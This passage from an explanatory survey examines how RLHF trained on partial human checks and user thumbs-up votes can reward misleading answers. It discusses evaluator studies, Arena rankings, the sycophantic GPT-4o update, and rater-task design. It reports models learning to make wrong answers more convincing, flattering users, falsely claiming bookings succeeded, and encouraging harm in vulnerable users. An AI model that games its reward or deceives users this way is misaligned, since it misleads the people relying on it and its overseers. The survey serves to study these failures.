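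The shortened stories create a separate problem. In the formula, a policy that lacks the information to answer stays near a = 50%, so it can improve only s, even if raters check often. A policy that can find the right answer can earn reward by giving it, and true answers are probably easier to defend with real quotations. Wen and colleagues used a reward that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to train a policy that usually couldn't find the right ones. The theory of raters with partial information requires only that the rater lack information, so depriving the policy of it too made their test less like the situation the theory describes. Companies that can't afford long inputs may train models this way, but a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would presumably fix the data.

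The higher accuracy in the rerun doesn't show that people would catch the remaining errors, because a policy can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more convincing. If accuracy rose from 50% to 72% but the false positive rate still rose from 47% to 70%, accepted wrong answers would fall from about 23% of all answers to 20%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but a checker would catch a much smaller share of the errors. Only a new human study could show whether this happens.

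The question-answering result therefore still supports the claim that an exploit can work on people. The evaluators had the full story, a financial reason to be right and no connection to the training, yet they accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. The critics' findings about the inputs explain why the policy learned to do this, but don't change the evaluators' verdicts. However, the result gives little support to the claim that ordinary training produces the same effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in a normal RLHF pipeline.

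### Why the programming result is stronger

The programming reward was closer to what checkers do. Wen and colleagues based it on the few simple tests that people in their pilot study had written for each program. They defined the "easiest" tests as those that the most programs from the starting model passed. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

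The policy also had a better chance of being right. By the critics' count, the code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases, far fewer than in question answering. A correct program always passed the two easy tests, so an incorrect program never received a higher reward than a correct one, but handling the difficult cases did not increase the reward. A rater who runs only two simple tests creates much the same incentive.

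Chandna and colleagues are also concerned that the code limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write dense code to fit. This could explain part of the loss of readability, but it doesn't easily explain why wrong programs passed tests that evaluators invented themselves. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems accounted for most of the effect in programming, though they did not retrain a model on this task.

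The programming experiment's reward came from a rule instead of people's ratings, and the rule ignored readability. Real raters might prefer clear code, so a reward model trained on their choices might have kept the programs readable. The experiment also had only ten evaluators, which is partly why the increase in their error rates was barely significant.

Programs can also become harder to judge without getting worse. If a model learns to avoid simple bugs, a larger share of its remaining errors will be subtle, and people will miss more of them even if the programs have improved. In two of the paper's examples, the trained model's wrong program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests than the starting model's did, but in two others it passed more. Comparing the average share of tests that wrong programs passed before and after RLHF would help to separate these explanations. The share of fully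 correct programs barely changed, so the evaluators' greater approval was misplaced either way.

### Later studies with people

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 help with parts of this dispute, although those described here don't compare human checks of the same model before and after RLHF. (An experiment in which people had 45 seconds to check solutions to maths problems is closer in design, but concerns training that makes outputs easier to check.)

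*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted different kinds of errors in models' chains of reasoning to see which ones readers notice. Omissions were the hardest to detect. Readers who noticed an error trusted the reasoning much less, but those who missed it trusted the reasoning almost as much as if it had no errors. If raters behave the same way, training would discourage missing steps less than false statements, because raters have to know what should be there to notice that a step is missing. The experiment planted its errors by hand, so it doesn't show that training makes omissions more common.

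*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether an explanation makes people accept wrong answers. High school graduates judged AI answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answers, while the other groups also saw some form of explanation. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

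People who saw an explanation defending the answer accepted 66% of answers, compared with 57% among those who saw no explanation. Acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%. The researchers' figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 54% to 57%, well within chance for groups this small. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the explanations seem to have helped people recognise correct answers without helping them much to reject wrong ones. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted about 47% of wrong answers.

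This comparison suggests that an argument doesn't automatically make a wrong answer much more convincing. In the RLHF experiment, answers came with arguments both before and after training, yet the false positive rate rose by over 23 points. The tasks and models are too different to compare the numbers directly, but the results are consistent with the view that an argument's effect depends partly on what it was optimised for.

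*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF, but it measures the model's language instead of people's ability to catch errors. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test based on a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements. This supports the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show whether a person with three minutes to check would accept more false answers.

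People can also become more confident in their checks without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A developer who judged the interface by participants' speed or confidence would have overestimated how much it helped.

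*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether people learn to distrust a misleading model. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation tested how much participants had come to rely on the model.

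When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them 67% of the time if it had been right before, but only 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. The model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answer.

Because the researchers instructed the model to argue for false answers, the study doesn't show that RLHF would teach it to do so. But it suggests that people who repeatedly deal with a misleading model may not become more suspicious on their own. Raters could learn from the same kind of feedback, but the developer could give it only on questions whose answers it already knows.

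## User votes and thumbs-up ratings as rewards

Chatbot users also rate answers, but nobody asks them to check anything or tests them on questions with known answers, as happens with paid raters. They choose when to vote, so a developer gets ratings only from users who felt like voting, and they may have only glanced at the answer. Someone who asked about the $20,000 loan might give the neat, wrong answer a thumbs-up and learn the real monthly payment from the bank a week later. By then they are unlikely to go back and change the rating.

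Users have some advantages over paid raters. They know what they wanted because they wrote the question, and they can sometimes test the answer, for instance by running the code. They also aren't paid a flat fee per task, so they can't earn money faster by rushing.

### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now just Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that ran the site at the time, explains how the votes become scores. The method is the Bradley-Terry model again, but each chatbot gets one number for all its answers:

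P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right)

The β values that best fit all the votes determine the ranking.

Votes can affect training as well as rankings. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. In October 2026, Arena reported using five million of its votes, along with explicit scoring criteria, to train image generators. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

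### Style control

By 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude models lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS suspected that style was part of the reason and added it to the regression:

P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms measure differences in length, headers, bold elements and lists. Each is the left answer's count minus the right's, divided by the sum of the two and then normalised. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference in length gives a term of size 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The γ values measure how much each feature affects votes, and the β values become scores adjusted for style.

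Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. The same advantage in lists gives a win rate of less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

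Even these modest effects changed the rankings considerably:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |

Length wasn't the main factor for every model. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th on all prompts, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. Even a small formatting coefficient can change a model's rank if its formatting differs a lot from other models'.

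LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Like AlpacaEval's correction for length, it can't show whether a longer answer won because of its length or its content. LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this, but Arena described a later analysis, which added a control for positive sentiment, as observational too. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena returned to uncorrected scores for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there.

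Style control, like the corrections to reward models, works only on features that someone has thought to count, so a false date that voters don't check still doesn't lower a model's rating.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick scored near the top of the leaderboard, but the site had tested a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened the rules.

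The case shows that a large developer tuned a model to please people and entered it in a contest judged by people. But voters may just have enjoyed talking to it. To show that voters overlooked mistakes, one would have to compare how often the two versions made them and how often voters chose answers that contained them.

A developer can also exploit votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of developers do this privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale the site uses, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The researchers also submitted their own variants to the real site and found that choosing the best score gave an advantage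 even when the variants were identical or nearly so.

If the variants are identical, the advantage comes only from chance. When each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves its score by about 11 points in either direction, and the luckiest of ten gains about 17 on average. A 100-point gain with that many votes would require differences in how much voters like the variants. Choosing the top scorer is then a form of best-of-n sampling over whole models. It favours real improvements, but also any variant whose flaws voters tend to miss.

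Arena still allows developers to test several anonymous variants before a release. Under its current policy, a developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Since September 2025, the site has also marked scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes. The new votes will probably lower a score that was high by chance, but not one that was high because of the variant's tone, since the new voters will probably like the tone too.

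### Careless votes

The harshest criticism of the site comes from Surge AI, which claims that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite", without reading carefully or checking facts. Surge sells human rating and data services, so it benefits if developers distrust free votes. Scale AI also sells rating services, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard based on user preferences, with its own style control. The two-second figure is probably rhetorical, but slower voters could also miss a mistake at the end of an answer.

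Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that their choices were arbitrary. In January 2026, the site applied its quality filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. This suggests that random clicking wasn't distorting the rankings much, but a filter for unusual voters won't detect a habit that most voters share.

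A change in May 2026 revealed two more systematic biases. Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The paid raters in the mouse-tracking study showed no bias towards either side, but they had signed up to compare answers, whereas these users had come to chat. Some users may have picked the first acceptable answer so they could carry on. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, but the changelog doesn't give the size of either bias.

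A few careless votes can matter when the leading models are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change the top-ranked model on most platforms. One of the researchers suggested that some voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", but added that nobody can know what they were thinking. The analysis shows how close the top models are, but it doesn't measure how many votes are careless.

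When Arena introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it explained that votes may not always reflect whether claims are true, because checking them by hand is slow. The new ranking combines votes with the correctness of the claims in a sample of answers. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users have to switch this ranking on, so the default ranking still relies on voters to check facts.

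### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of user feedback involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

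OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

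Adding a thumbs-up reward could make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores the honest answer one point higher, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs-up reward has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points overall. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These weights and scores are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

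OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like the update. But this test relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

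Most of this was sycophancy rather than exploitation of limited attention, since more reading time wouldn't necessarily change how a user rates an answer that praises their bad business plan. Attention matters when the answer also contains a checkable error, such as a wrong profit margin, that the user doesn't look for because the answer agrees with them. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

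Timing is a separate problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone encouraged to quit a job can rate the answer immediately, but even a very careful reader may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

The incident is still important evidence about ordinary training because a commercial developer used real feedback, nobody was trying to produce a sycophantic model, and users approved of the result at first. But OpenAI called its findings an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, so we can't tell from the incident how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

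### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when user feedback is the main reward. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already undergone safety training, on conversations with users simulated by language models, which also rated the replies. Since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to one conversation instead of comparing two, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples. In each round, the model produced new conversations and learned from those with especially high or low ratings.

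In one setting that closely resembles the theory of raters with partial information, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue without mentioning the error, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Even a user who read the chat more carefully couldn't detect the lie without checking with the airline.

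In other settings the problem was closer to sycophancy. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for them, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also increased in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore made only a small share of users vulnerable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that supported harmful behaviour. The rest preferred appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to the others.

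If a model had to give everyone the same kind of reply, it would lose far more reward from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. But if it can tell the groups apart, it can give each group the kind of reply that group rates highly. The description didn't have to mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

Ordinary safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on these tests matched the original model's. A test that averages over typical users will barely detect behaviour that only a few users see.

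The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a problem.

The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can teach a model to target people, but it doesn't measure how many real users give such feedback. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, and they made sure the vulnerable users could be identified from the text. Real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise or may react differently. A real traveller would eventually discover they had no ticket and might leave an angry rating, but the simulated conversations ended after a reply or two. Williams and colleagues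 ran no experiments with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

Commercial training also differs from the experiment because it combines user feedback with other rewards. The GPT-4o update suggests that those rewards can prevent manipulation only while they have enough weight. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in one respect. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the habits that raters share. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may know a good deal about the user who rates its answer.

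### What users notice and AI judges miss

User feedback is free and plentiful, and it comes from the people the model is meant to help. It can also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere, especially when users explain what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much such corrections help a model revise an answer.

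Researchers took answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and maths, and had a model insert one of four kinds of error into each. For example, it might delete the condition from a database command so that the command erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then tried to improve the answer, either with or without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with a comment that explained the solution and 86.3% without one. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, it fixed 89% with a comment and 70% without. The smaller model Qwen3-8B fixed 53% of the real cases with a comment and 26% without.

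The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should always have preferred that revision. For real conversations, it did so in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B, with ties counted as mistakes. Revisions made without feedback had more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones, and the researchers conclude that the judge was biased towards style. A developer who relied on this judge could easily decide that user feedback was useless.

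The result for real conversations is less certain than it looks, because an AI model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes there may have been reasonable choices. On the planted errors, where the verdicts are more reliable, the judge still chose the right revision only 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash.

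These were written corrections, which give a model far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The closest thing to a thumbs-down in the study was a comment that said only that the answer was wrong. It raised the share of errors the larger model fixed from 86.3% to 89.7%, and the share the smaller one fixed from 49.2% to 59.5%. In that test, however, there was always an error to fix. A real thumbs-down might mean that the user disliked the tone, or wanted a vegan recipe without having asked for one. A model used to sort comments from real conversations classified only 47.9% as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

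Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback to revise individual answers, not to train a model, though they expect training on it to help too. Training would raise a further problem. A correction is good evidence of a mistake, but users correct only the mistakes they notice, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that an answer is entirely right.

Arena scores AI agents on how well they respond to correction. Until September 2026, the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The new version also gives credit for turns that need no correction. This is fairer to accurate models, but it could also reward a model for mistakes its users don't catch.

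## Designing the rating task to get careful judgements

A developer can do little about how carefully users read before they vote, but it decides how much time paid raters get, what they must fill in and what it pays them for.

### More labels or more time

If a developer has 1,000 hours of rating time, it can collect 60,000 labels at one minute each or 6,000 at ten minutes each. The quick labels are usually the better choice if hurried raters only make random mistakes. When raters choose at random in a share ε of comparisons, the margin between two answers is multiplied by 1 − ε, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many labels to measure it equally well. Ten times as many labels therefore make up for random choices in up to 68% of comparisons.

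The calculation changes if hurried raters all miss the same thing. Suppose careful raters, who spend ten minutes, would choose a plain, correct answer over a polished one with an error near the end 60% of the time. One-minute raters, who seldom reach the error, would choose the correct answer only 45% of the time. The ten-minute labels give an estimate of about 60%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, and the one-minute labels give about 45%, with a margin of 0.4 points. The one-minute labels therefore rank the answer with the error higher, and collecting more of them would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

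The developer could also split the budget, spending 900 hours on quick labels and 100 on slow ones. The 600 slow labels would measure one preference to within about four points, enough to reveal a 15-point gap. They would reveal much less if they were spread over many types of answer. Allowing ten minutes per label also doesn't ensure that raters check carefully, because a rater paid per label can still finish in one minute.

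### Questions with known answers

Developers can find out which raters are paying attention by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people recruited through the site Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

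For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two questions came with an instruction to select a particular response to receive the bonus. The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

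The disguised questions were somewhat better at separating careful raters from careless ones, but the gap was 11 points, less than one question in seven. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether money made anyone more careful. The instructed questions were also an awkward comparison. To earn the bonus on one of them, raters had to choose advice on how to humiliate an ex on social media, even though the task was to pick the safer response.

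Like other attention checks, golden questions of this kind mainly detect random inattention. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to pick them, choosing pairs for which its predicted preference was almost certain. If the reward model has learned the raters' blind spots, its answers may be wrong, and the bonus will go to people who miss the same flaws. The researchers suggest having experts filter the selected pairs, which should help if the experts read each response in full.

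To catch systematic inattention, a developer could write golden questions in which the only serious flaw is somewhere raters seldom look, such as the bathroom-cleaning answer that ends by recommending bleach and ammonia. These questions only work if raters don't recognise them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify such questions collectively and then give them extra attention. The risk is greatest when a developer reuses a small set, but questions with unusually clear answers may stand out even without reuse.

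Raters can also adapt without spotting any golden questions. In the model Liu and colleagues use, a rater weighs the effort of working carefully against the chance of a bonus. If effort were fixed, errors in awarding the bonus would fall exponentially as the number of golden questions grew. But a more precise test also lets raters reduce their effort to just above the level needed to pass, so the developer's loss because it cannot observe effort falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces this loss by a factor of about 4.5.

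### Feedback and pay

Workers can also learn from golden questions. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) had workers draw a box around every face in photographs that contained between one and 14 faces. The more faces there were, the more of them workers missed. This task is a bit like looking for mistakes in a long answer, because the worker doesn't know in advance how many there are to find.

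The researchers compared several ways to improve the work. Their accuracy score measures how closely workers' boxes overlap with the correct ones and counts a missed face as zero:

| Task design | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with one price for 1–7 faces and another for 8–14 | 73.7 |
| Golden questions with feedback | 75.5 |
| Workers find the faces, then others draw a few boxes each | 71.7 |
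| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay plus a bonus for each further correct box | 59.5 |
| Workers take turns adding to the same image | 55.6 |

Only feedback improved on the baseline. After a golden question, which has a known answer, workers saw the correct boxes beside their own, including boxes for any faces they had missed. A refined version of the feedback, which added warnings and bonuses based on accuracy, scored about 7% above the baseline.

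Pay may still matter, even though the per-box bonus failed. The guaranteed payment was only four cents per image, and workers may not have trusted the researchers to pay the bonus. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which higher pay improved work when extra effort could make a difference. Extra effort can make a difference in checking an answer. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, although a contractor's productivity quotas can bring it back.

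Feedback can address systematic inattention because it shows people what they didn't know they were missing. A rater who approves the bathroom-cleaning answer and is then shown its last line may read to the end next time. But raters may learn to look only for the kinds of mistake that appear in the golden questions. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from a box-drawing task, where the correct answer is much clearer than in most comparisons of chatbot responses.

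### Asking the same question twice

Many comparisons have no agreed answer to check a rater against, but a developer can show the rater the same pair twice and see whether the choice changes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that this can measure effort better than checking the rater's choices against an expert's, especially where people are evenly divided. A careful rater will often disagree with the expert on such a pair but may still make the same choice both times.

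That opinion is not always stable, however. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. This figure doesn't show whether the raters were paying attention. It could come from raters who flipped a coin in a random 40% of comparisons each time and otherwise never changed their minds. It could also come from fully attentive raters who, each time, had an 80% chance of choosing the response they usually prefer. When testing models, the researchers used only the comparisons in which a rater had called one response "much better", because "slightly better" choices were less consistent. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out close pairs, where a careful check might matter most.

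A rater who skips the last paragraph of a response both times they judge it will probably give the same verdict each time. Removing inconsistent raters therefore reduces random inattention but can increase the share of labels from raters with stable bad habits. It is also hard to choose a cutoff for inconsistency. In the PluriHarms ratings of harmful prompts, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds a continuous range of inconsistency rather than separate groups of good and bad raters.

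### Making raters look at what they skip

A more direct way to keep raters from skipping the ends of answers is to have them mark every sentence as correct, wrong or uncertain. If two answers have 25 sentences each, a ten-minute limit allows 12 seconds per sentence. That is enough time to read a claim but rarely enough to look it up without help from an AI model.

Marking individual sentences also produces more detailed training data. If the answer that recommends bleach and ammonia wins a comparison, the reward model learns to favour everything in it. If a rater marks the last sentence as dangerous, the developer can penalise that sentence and still reward the rest. But a hurried rater can click "correct" 50 times without reading, and raters have no sentence to mark when an answer leaves out a necessary warning.

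A click doesn't show why a rater chose an answer, so the task can ask for separate scores for accuracy and style. A rater could then give the well-formatted loan answer full marks for style and none for accuracy, but only after checking the sum. The two scores may also influence each other, much as an assertive tone affected the errors that crowdworkers marked in a study by Hosking and colleagues. A stronger task would require raters to provide evidence that they checked the answer, such as the monthly payment shown by a loan calculator.

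Developers can also ask raters about the end of a response, such as what its last paragraph recommends. Chang and colleagues used summaries to screen their workers, which is a looser check, and the workers who failed had done only 9.4% of the tasks. A question about the ending should catch more specific lapses, but raters can learn to skip straight to it, so it would be better to ask about an unpredictable part. Such questions test whether raters have read the response but not whether they have checked it, since a rater can correctly report that the loan answer ends with $433.33 without knowing that the figure is wrong.

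None of the studies discussed here measures how much the labels improve when raters mark individual sentences, give separate scores or answer questions about endings. To test this fairly, researchers would plant errors late in some responses, give two groups of raters the same total time, and have only one group use a form with these features. They would then compare how many errors each group missed, since the form could easily improve agreement without improving accuracy.

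### JudgmentBench

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can also direct raters' attention to things they might overlook. *JudgmentBench* tests whether experts judge better with a rubric than by simply comparing two outputs. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against an opponent's brief.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set the level for six aspects of quality at once, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs against an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

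The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric 4.73. Yet lawyers comparing outputs favoured the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, whereas rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling all the lawyers' judgements on each task widened the difference. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. One reason is that outputs of different quality received the same points on about three-quarters of the rubric criteria.

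But the better outputs were nearly always longer. Someone who always chose the longer output would have been right 99.3% of the time, so the lawyers weren't following that rule. To see how much length mattered, the researchers kept the excellent outputs and regenerated the weaker ones to be longer than them by about as much as they had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

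The researchers divided the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

Before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

After: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for excellent outputs, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). This figure does not measure how much of the advantage of comparisons over rubrics is due to length.

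The calculation assumes that reversing the length difference changes nothing else. A longer version may contain more useful analysis, so some of the effect the formula attributes to length may be a real improvement. If the assumption holds, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57% of the time when the lengths were equal, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. Those figures come from different sets of outputs, though, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

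The result is good evidence that comparisons can recover an intended ranking quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the lawyers judged carefully, because the researchers didn't plant errors and count how many the lawyers noticed. The researchers suggest that comparisons may have been faster partly because lawyers relied on shortcuts such as length. The median time doesn't show whether they did, since each lawyer compared the same three outputs in three pairs, and remembering them could also have made the comparisons faster.

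The experiment also doesn't show that directing attention is useless, because these rubrics may have listed the wrong things or failed to match the six qualities that the researchers varied. The intended ranking was somewhat uncertain too, as GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. And unlike a comparison, a rubric records which criterion an output failed.

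### Auditing labels for the rater's state

Raters may also judge differently after hours of stressful work, however well designed the form is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, published in September 2026, proposes an audit for this effect. It uses "state" to mean a rater's mood and self-control as well as attention. Its main hypothesis is that people under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The proposal has no results yet, and most of the evidence that rating work is stressful comes from content moderation.

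The researchers use illustrative numbers to show why a large dataset wouldn't remove the bias. If raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raises their preference for a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by three points, whether there are 6,000 labels or 60,000. An even choice then becomes 53 to 47, which gives that response 0.12 points of extra reward. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of that response by about 3.3.

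Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If people work in groups of n and their judgements have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 raters who each give one label, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

The audit examines models' answers to 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each practical suggestion. If strained raters shaped the reward, answers should validate feelings much earlier and more heavily on prompts about distress than on neutral ones. But a company could also have produced this pattern by deliberately training for warmth,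 so the outputs alone can't establish the cause.

A developer that knows who made each label, and when, can check whether labels change during a shift or change for several raters at the same time. It could learn more by randomly assigning pairs to the start or end of a shift, because the difficulty of the pairs then wouldn't explain a difference in labels. The same test would also detect ordinary fatigue.

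### Mouse and eye movements as a reward

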